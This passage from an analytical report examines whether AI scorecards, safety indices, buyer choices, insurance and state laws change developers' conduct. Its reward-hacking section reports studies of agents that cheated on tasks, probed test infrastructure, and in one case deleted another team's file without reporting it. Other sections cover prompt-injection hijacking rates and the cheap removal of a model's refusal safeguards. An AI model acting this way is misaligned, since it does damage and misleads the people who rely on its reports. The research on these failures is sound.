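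The improvement was also narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) compared results for lighter and darker faces on several tasks. Microsoft's accuracy differed by only 0.13 percentage points for guessing gender, which the auditors had tested, but by 18.35 points for guessing age. Amazon's results were similar. Age is harder to guess, so some of this gap might exist anyway, but the pattern resembles that of the carmakers who strengthened only the side that IIHS crash-tested. In *Two-Face* (2021), another team altered the pictures with filters and found that Microsoft's software was the most accurate overall but still did worst on Black women.

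Some of the audited companies later withdrew or restricted their facial analysis products. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, and Amazon suspended police use of its product the same month. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would stop offering software that guesses people's gender, age or emotions. Critics had taken their main figures from the audits, but IBM and Amazon acted during nationwide protests against police violence, which probably influenced the timing more.

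### Disclosure rose and then fell

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for what they make public about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Much of the rise in 2024 came directly from the scoring. The researchers had begun asking companies to submit their own reports, and in the process each company disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators, on average. This is the clearest case of a scorecard getting AI companies to publish information.

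The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers added new indicators and graded companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. The average may have dropped partly because the test was harder and the new entrants were weaker. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

Companies that prepared their own reports and worked more with the researchers scored considerably higher. A high score therefore partly reflects how much staff time a company was willing to spend on the index. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, and those customers may influence what the companies disclose more than the index does.

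### Four rounds of the AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their disclosure. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The 37 indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

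| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July (maximum 4.3) | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

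Anthropic received the top grade, a C, in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2024. A year and a half later, the top grade had risen only to a C+.

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the institute changed the assessment between the last two editions, adding an expert to the panel and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. Reviewers' standards can also be unclear. One wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", although METR had by then published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewer may have had a more formal audit in mind.

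Larger changes in rank are more informative. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who find flaws linked to catastrophic risks. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors.

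At least one company has published a policy that the index had marked companies down for withholding. In July 2025 the institute noted that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, the rules for employees who want to report a danger. By June 2026 Anthropic had published one too. Campaigners had also been asking for these policies, and California had passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers, so the change can't be attributed to the index alone.

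A published policy doesn't guarantee good treatment of employees. Reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. In Meta's case, they cited the company's active enforcement of an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it.

Several of the more demanding practices that raise a company's score on the index are still absent or rare. No company ran controlled trials of how much the models graded in 2026 help people do harm, and almost none arranged a fully independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, disclosing that outside testers finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company for a period.

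### Promises that companies can rewrite

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 of these plans against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower scores for vague wording, such as a statement that a company "may consider" pausing.

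Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could improve greatly by adopting practices their competitors already use. The gap was widest for governance, which includes deciding who is responsible for risk and who checks their work. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

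These scores measure only what companies have written down. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Its draft framework had also set specific limits on dangerous abilities, but xAI removed those limits from the final version. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. Companies' scores may also be hard to compare, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

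Companies can also withdraw a promise after receiving credit for it. The 34% was for a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with a policy that weakened its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar commitments, and some companies now take their competitors' behaviour into account. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative.

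One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic kept its C+ and first place anyway, partly because its framework was still more detailed than any other. This means a company can lower its standards considerably and still rank first if its competitors' standards are even lower.

### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of what models do in tests, on December 1, 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, though not every model was tested on every benchmark. The company writes the tests, runs new models on them and publishes every result. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't include them in training data.

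One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent takes a forbidden or misleading shortcut instead of doing its task properly. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios. In one, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. The results for 20 models range from almost no cheating to cheating in most runs:

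| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a single grade for the company would hide most of the difference. The ranking also depends on which danger is tested. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these attacks, while an attacker with 15 attempts had a 94.3% chance of success against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

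A model with a low score in the tracker can still behave badly in other tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September that the model attempted forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute's testers had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks and used an earlier version of the model than the one that leads Gray Swan's ranking. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported that the institute had also tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks in July, and that all five cheated.

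### Raising a score without improving the model

A developer that can choose which results to publish can get a better score from the same model. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer, and ranks models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed some of the findings.

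Even if all 27 versions were equally good, some would score higher than others by chance. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the 27 will on average be about 20 points above that version's true level, an advantage that a company with only one attempt doesn't get.

Luck was only part of the reason for Meta's high ranking. The version of Llama 4 that came second on the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked about 30 places lower when it was tested later.

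Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, without the developer planning it, as METR found in its 2026 pilot. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models' attempts at a set of hacking tasks. Cheating included finding the answer online. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. In an earlier audit of its logs for 40 hacking tasks, NIST, the US standards agency, found only four solutions copied from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. How much cheating an auditor finds probably depends a lot on the models, the tasks and how closely someone reads the logs.

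Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. A scorecard that counted only web searches would have exaggerated the improvement.

Gray Swan's policy of publishing every result prevents developers from picking the best of 27 scores, and its private questions make answers harder to memorise. But a developer can still write similar scenarios and train on them. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, which might give paying customers useful practice. Such training may improve real behaviour, since a model that learns not to delete other people's files in a test may also leave them alone in an office. But it is hard to tell whether the model has learned the general lesson. Cotra has the same worry about the alignment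 benchmarks that companies report, since training may only have taught models to do well on them.

### How to show that a tracker changes conduct

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will make companies compete on safety as well as ability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The tracker is only days old, so its results can't yet show whether it has done so. They do provide a baseline, which the facial analysis study lacked for Amazon and Kairos.

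A fall in cheating over the next year wouldn't be enough to show that the tracker had influenced developers, who were already working on the problem. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, and Anthropic released both before the tracker existed. Developers also have a commercial reason to continue, because few customers want an agent that fakes its work.

For the best models, the measurements are also too rough to detect small improvements. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the next version scored 2%, the difference could easily be due to chance. An effect would be much easier to see at xAI, whose model cheated in about half of its runs.

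Gray Swan, which is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, could run an experiment to separate the effect of publication from the general trend. It could quietly test models on all 12, publish the results for six chosen at random, and hold back the other six for a year. If models then improved more on the published six, publication would be the most likely reason. However, buyers would go without half of the results for that year.

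Even this would only show that publication improves test scores. To find out whether models had also become safer, Gray Swan would need a second, unpublished test of each behaviour, with different tasks. If cheating fell only in the published test, developers would have improved their scores without doing much to reduce cheating elsewhere.

The best evidence would come from ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's website, *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, collects users' complaints about AI agents. It lists 3,607 incidents and classes 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the incidents, an AI model sorted them into categories, and the number of complaints will grow as more people use agents. Developers could more usefully publish the number of confirmed incidents per million tasks, although a company that looked harder for incidents would appear worse.

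OpenAI has named the government institutes that found flaws in its products and explained what it fixed. If a company similarly said that a low score had led it to retrain a model or delay a launch, that would be good evidence of the score's influence, particularly if internal records from the time supported it.

### Laws, rivals and companies that did nothing

New laws probably explain much of the recent improvement in safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated theirs as legal deadlines approached in the European Union and the United States. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for breaking it. xAI updated its framework even though it had stopped answering the AI Safety Index's survey. Over the same period, companies weakened their promises to pause and still ran no trials of how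 their newest models might help people do harm. If low grades had been the main pressure, these weak areas should have improved too.

The law may also discourage companies from making the precise promises that Stelling and colleagues reward with higher scores. A precise promise is easier to break and so more likely to lead to a fine. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend vague wording, even though it lowers the company's score.

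Some of the work on frameworks also began before anyone graded it. Companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the first AI Safety Index. The scorecards can't have caused that promise, though they may have made it more embarrassing to break. Competition could add similar pressure, because once one company has published a detailed plan, others find it harder to say that doing so is impractical.

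Some companies did not change course after public embarrassment. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework, including Mistral and Z.ai. Those two still had none in the July 2026 index, and neither did Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed the commitments. Z.ai deferred entirely to government guidance on existential safety, an approach reviewers described as "complete passivity". Mistral's leaders have played down the most serious risks from AI, so a low grade from people who worry about those risks may not trouble them much.

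## How deployers, buyers and insurers use evaluations

A developer that ignores a low grade may still care about losing customers. Suppose an evaluator finds that attackers can easily trick a model into leaking data, and a bank about to buy the model reads the report. The bank could choose another model, keep this one away from customer records, add its own filters, or ask for a lower price until the developer fixes the flaw. Any of these puts pressure on the developer, but only if the bank sees the finding, thinks it applies to its own use, and has another model it could use instead.

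### What buyers look at

Many deployers seem to want outside evaluations but struggle to get them. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that deployers interviewed for an earlier Fathom article said they needed independent evidence they could point to, but had no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, said clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". The interviews can't show how common the problem is, and Fathom itself campaigns for independent verification.

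Procurement rules don't necessarily steer buyers towards outside evidence. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies buying a language model to get certain documents from the vendor, including a model card and an acceptable use policy, both of which vendors normally write themselves.

There is more evidence about capability than about safety. Caoui (2025) analyzed people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers and found that users preferred models with better benchmark scores. This shows that benchmarks measure something users like, but not that anyone consulted the scores before choosing. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, argues that customers will pay more for a model that is significantly better or that they trust more, though usage data alone can't separate these two reasons.

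Buyers who rely on rankings can easily read too much into them. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that luck had raised the top model's score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. Twelve of the benchmarks could not reliably rank the models in their leading group. The best model also depends on the job. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that rankings varied substantially across four areas of banking, so a model that does well at managing IT may do badly at compliance.

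None of these studies tested whether a published safety finding changed what anyone bought.

### Whether buyers can leave

Most buyers have alternatives. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once and that new models gained users quickly. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which added data from Microsoft's cloud service, found that most firms still concentrated their use on one model.

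A buyer may also believe a safety finding and choose the riskier model anyway. Suppose a cheaper model would save a company $1 million a year but raise the yearly chance of a $5 million security breach from 1% to 12%. The extra expected loss is $550,000 a year, which is less than the savings, so the cheaper model still looks like the better deal. It looks even better to the company if customers would bear most of the $5 million loss.

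### Labels on AI products

Consumers rarely have time to read an evaluation, so a label on the product might suit them better. Experiments on such labels give mixed results.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that agreed too readily with its users. The 2,610 participants saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy. The two sycophancy warnings made people see the chatbot as less objective but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. People who saw them also felt as understood and cared for as those who saw no label. A company loses little if its customers trust its product slightly less but keep following its advice.

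People may respond more to a label that helps them choose between products. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), 610 participants used a simulated shop where sharing personal data could bring benefits but also risked a leak. They then stated how much they would pay for a label revealing whether future AI systems handled data safely. On average, they offered slightly more than the theoretically ideal amount. But the label in the experiment was always right, and no real evaluator can guarantee that.

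People who say they value certificates may not act on them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. It also cites a 2024 study that found no effect of AI certification labels.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews films and apps for families, also rates AI products for parents. In April 2025 it judged that chatbots designed as companions posed an unacceptable risk to anyone under 18. It had tested several products, including Character.AI, whose maker announced that October that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then bereaved parents had sued the company and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. The rating may have contributed to the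 company's decision, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the lawsuits and the inquiry.

The episode also doesn't show that parents acted on the rating. In a survey Common Sense ran that spring, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. A school district can act on a bad rating more easily than a parent can, because it can block a product on every device it owns. But teenagers can still use the product on their own phones.

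### American companies and Chinese models

American companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models is a good test of this route, because the models were cheap and a government evaluator published clear warnings about them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025. By August 2026 it had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable than the DeepSeek report, though the two used different tests.

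| | DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Probably the best open-weight model at release; similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 |
| Agent hijacking (hidden instructions that divert an agent) | The most secure model was 12 times as likely to obey as leading US models | No publicly known attack worked; custom attacks worked more easily than on closed US models |
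| Misuse | With a common jailbreak, the most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to develop exploits in ten test tasks |

A buyer who read only the capability results would have learned nothing about agent security or safeguards. Z.ai itself published capability scores for GLM-5.2 but none for the other two.

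Some buyers may have discounted the DeepSeek report because of who published it. In CAISI's announcement, the commerce secretary said the report made clear "that American AI dominates", which could make a careful evaluation look like an advertisement for American companies.

At least one finding has reached a deployer. In April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees wrote to Airbnb about its use of Chinese AI, and their letter cites CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). But the model Airbnb described to investigators was Alibaba's Qwen, and a test of DeepSeek's models is weak evidence about Qwen.

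In a report published on November 20, 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China concluded that American companies were increasingly adopting Chinese models because they were "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in a ranking the committees used. A company that wanted to download and adapt a strong model therefore had few American models to choose from, though it could still buy access to closed ones.

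IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three companies used the models:

- Airbnb ran customised versions of Qwen for an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day, and for summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
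- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

DoorDash's estimate suggests that switching costs were not the main reason it stayed. According to Quartz (2026), its AI research lab had posted that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it had used before. Cursor's customers could not have looked up evaluations of the model Composer 2 came from unless they knew which model it was. The committees proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would help by listing the models inside a product.

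Airbnb kept using the model and ran it on servers in the United States. The committees agreed that this greatly reduces the chance of user data going straight to China, but it doesn't make the model any harder to hijack.

In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at a Washington think tank, gives a blunter explanation, saying that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". That may be unfair to some companies, since one that uses a model to summarise support calls has little reason to care whether the model would also help someone hack a browser. The victims of such hacking are other people, so even a well-informed buyer would pay little to prevent it.

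Some users want weak safeguards. A report that a model never refuses to develop exploits gives criminals a reason to choose it. Criminals can also remove the safeguards from models they download. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, someone cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

The developers would also have lost little if these customers had left. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba would presumably prefer to keep a well-known user, but it would lose no licence fee if that user left. This may change because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

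Use of Chinese models grew sharply while CAISI was publishing its warnings. In the week ending November 22, 2026, six of the nine most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, compared with one a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The six Chinese models processed 111 trillion tokens that week, and the three American models processed 19 trillion. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, because it excludes developers' own services and models that companies run themselves. Yicai Global also notes that non-Chinese rivals remain strong in the work that customers pay most for.

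This growth shows that the warnings did not stop adoption, but adoption might have grown even faster without CAISI's reports, since Chinese models improved over the same year. Price probably mattered too, though the evidence conflicts. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed ones of equal intelligence, whereas CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best to reach similar performance. CAISI compared the cost of finishing tasks, and a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many more tokens.

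A marketplace such as OpenRouter could test whether safety findings affect which models customers use. It could show evaluators' safety results beside each model to a random half of its customers, then compare the models the two groups used over the following months. Without an experiment like this, the case provides no causal evidence of whether the findings have an effect.

### From the model to the deployed system

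A buyer has to work out whether an evaluation applies to their own product. A deployer adds instructions, data, tools and human checks to a model, and any of these can make it safer or more dangerous. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the same model could give different results on another host, especially on security and safeguards.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the version, purpose, users and conditions that the evaluator examined. They point out that if one company uses a model to draft emails and another uses it to screen job applicants, only the second use may need an independent evaluation. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate deployed systems, so they would benefit from more of this work.

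General safety tests can miss large failures in a specific setting, such as Nigerian financial technology. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026) tested six models on the kinds of messages that Nigerian banks and their customers receive. Mistral Small, which had a good reputation for safety, produced harmful output 99.4% of the time before the researchers applied a remedy. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 81.8% of genuine bank messages. Two widely used safety benchmarks contain no messages of this kind, so a bank that relied on them would have had no warning of either failure.

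The whole evaluation cost less than $2.50 in model usage fees, not counting the work of writing the test, which is often the hard part. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, told Fathom about a carmaker that worried its AI assistant might distract drivers. No benchmark covered this, so her company had to invent a test.

Evidence from real use would help most, but it is scattered. The developer knows how it built and tested the model, while the deployer may have complaint records, logs and some idea of how often staff overrule the system. Kalkar and colleagues say that organisations often don't collect this information, and that deployers rarely have the developer's information. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm and could not give the state's auditor complete and timely records.

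One proposal is that an evaluator should see both the developer's and the deployer's information and give each only the findings about its own system. A hospital could then learn how often a model invents drug doses in its letters without seeing the developer's trade secrets. The developer would learn about failures that its own tests had missed.

### Insurance

An insurer could give AI developers a financial reason to do well on an evaluation, even if no law required it, by refusing to cover a system that failed or charging less for one that passed. American car insurers already pay for IIHS's crash tests, and they save money when cars become safer.

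A few companies examine AI systems before insuring them. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses the AI tool first, and the policy pays for certain losses if the tool later performs worse than expected. An insurer that tests a product has a reason to be strict, since it loses money if its assessment is too generous. But this kind of policy covers declines in performance, so a chatbot that was always bad at a task might never trigger a payment.

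Another approach separates the test from the insurance policy. The AI Underwriting Company publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Outside assessors check agents against it, and the company intends certification to make the agents easier to insure. A member of the company's staff contributed to the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

In late 2025, by contrast, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A blanket exclusion does not reward a deployer for testing its system, because it applies regardless of the results.

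These examples show that insurers can use test results, but not that a good result has lowered anyone's premium or that a bad one has led a developer to fix a model. Unsettled liability is one obstacle. Fathom notes that when a system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm, it is mostly unclear whether the evaluator, the deployer or the developer has to pay. Evaluators need insurance themselves for the same reason, and Brown wants policies designed for their work.

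Insurers also have to worry about many customers making claims at once. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a year, and their failures are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims. If all 1,000 rely on the same flawed model, the insurer might get none for years and then hundreds in a week. The insurer would therefore want to know which model each customer uses, but a customer whose software contains a renamed model may not know.

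## How findings gain force through legislatures, regulators and courts

An evaluator that can't order a developer to fix a problem can give its evidence to legislators, regulators or courts, which have powers it lacks. Each uses evidence differently.

### From a speech to a lawsuit

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives real help with cyberattacks, and the developer releases it without fixing the problem. A legislator who quotes the finding in a debate puts some political pressure on the company, but the company doesn't have to answer. Nobody has to check the finding first, so a legislator can quote a weak result as confidently as a strong one.

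If a legislature passes a law requiring evaluation, an AI company can no longer turn evaluators away. It may still be free to ignore the findings unless the law also requires it to fix the problems they identify.

A regulator can open an investigation based on a finding that would not prove a violation by itself. For example, if an evaluator has recorded 20 successful attacks through a developer's public interface, the regulator can then demand the developer's logs and emails, which may show how often criminals used the same method and when staff learned of it.

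In a lawsuit, the developer's lawyers can question the evaluator about its methods, its funding and the attempts that failed. A US federal judge can exclude an expert's evidence if the methods behind it are unreliable. A private report to the developer may be more useful to a victim than a public one, because its date shows that the developer knew about the flaw before anyone was hurt. A confidentiality clause usually doesn't prevent a court from ordering the developer to produce the report. But a case can take years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

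### The UK committee's request for METR's report

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already considering compulsory testing before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In September 2026 the committee invited four AI companies to a hearing. One of the questions it listed in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) was whether the law should require safety testing before release.

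On November 27 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's full report, including the evidence Anthropic had redacted. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, Byrne gave the company until December 4 to supply it or explain each redaction. White replied for Anthropic on the deadline and refused to provide the redacted evidence. White's letter gave the same general reasons for all the redactions, commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers, and did not explain each one.

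Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reasons not to publish the material, but argued that it could still show it to a committee in private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies "are prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

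Byrne's argument is a good answer to the reasons Anthropic gave, since a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models. Anthropic could still object that the committee might leak the report, but White did not raise this in the letter.

Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents, but they struggle to enforce these orders against companies based abroad. In 2018 another committee obtained internal Facebook documents by ordering an American software executive who was visiting London to hand them over. Byrne's letters were requests, and so far they have produced only a signed explanation, though METR could not have demanded even that.

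### What three American states enacted in 2026

California, Connecticut and Illinois each gave outside evaluators a legal role in 2026. California and Connecticut use the term *independent verification organisation* for a government-designated or government-licensed assessor of AI systems. The details below come from the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the Californian law.

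| | California SB 813 | Connecticut HB 5222 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be evaluated | Nobody | Nobody | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who sees the results | No rule for individual results; the state gets a yearly report on each evaluator's methods | The state gets data and a yearly report from each evaluator | The public, the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general get a redacted report |
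| What a bad result triggers | Nothing automatic | The evaluator can require corrections or withdraw its verification | Nothing automatic, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company broke its own safety framework |
| Timing | State publishes its criteria by January 2028 | October 2027 to March 2031 | Yearly audits from January 2028 |

California's law mainly helps people who want to hire a competent evaluator. The state will designate evaluators that meet its criteria for expertise and independence, and can suspend them for misconduct. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors.

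If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A company can therefore cite the audit in its defence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The clause refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result, so courts may have to decide how to treat an audit with poor results.

Connecticut offers companies a similar benefit with more conditions. Fathom describes the reward for volunteering as a seal of approval and evidence to use in court. In a private lawsuit over injury or property damage, a developer can show that a state-approved evaluator verified its model against the specific risk at issue, but it can't use this to defend itself against the attorney general or a state agency.

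A developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the evaluator or failed to make a correction the evaluator required. The last condition gives evaluators a little power, because a company that ignores a required correction can no longer cite its verification in court. That power matters only to companies that expect to be sued, and even they can avoid the arrangement by not volunteering.

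Fathom says the state sets the safety goals, but under the Act each evaluator proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the targets it will test against. The state decides whether to approve the evaluator. An evaluator might propose lenient targets to attract customers, and officials might miss this if they don't read the applications carefully. The state can remove an evaluator if a model it verified causes the harm that verification was supposed to prevent and this reveals a serious weakness in the evaluator's methods.

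A review of Connecticut's pilot is due by the end of 2028, 15 months after the pilot starts. Many injury lawsuits take longer than that to reach trial, so the review will probably contain little evidence about how verification affects them. CBIA, a Connecticut business association, lists the pilot among its concerns about uncertainty for developers in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*.

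### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires companies to undergo an evaluation. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, campaigners had sought mandatory audits in the earlier California and New York laws, but neither final law included them.

Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company has published a safety framework, followed it and made the disclosures the Act requires. The company must give them all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require them to read these on its premises and forbid them from taking notes or making copies. The company chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

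The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the same redacted copy to the state, so at first officials see no more than the public does. The company makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. Officials may be able to get the full text later. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain some.

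A company that doesn't comply with its own framework is breaking the law, though a bad audit is not an offence in itself. An auditor who reports noncompliance therefore alerts the attorney general to a possible violation. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. The penalties section does not provide for stopping a release. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that private citizens can't sue under the Act.

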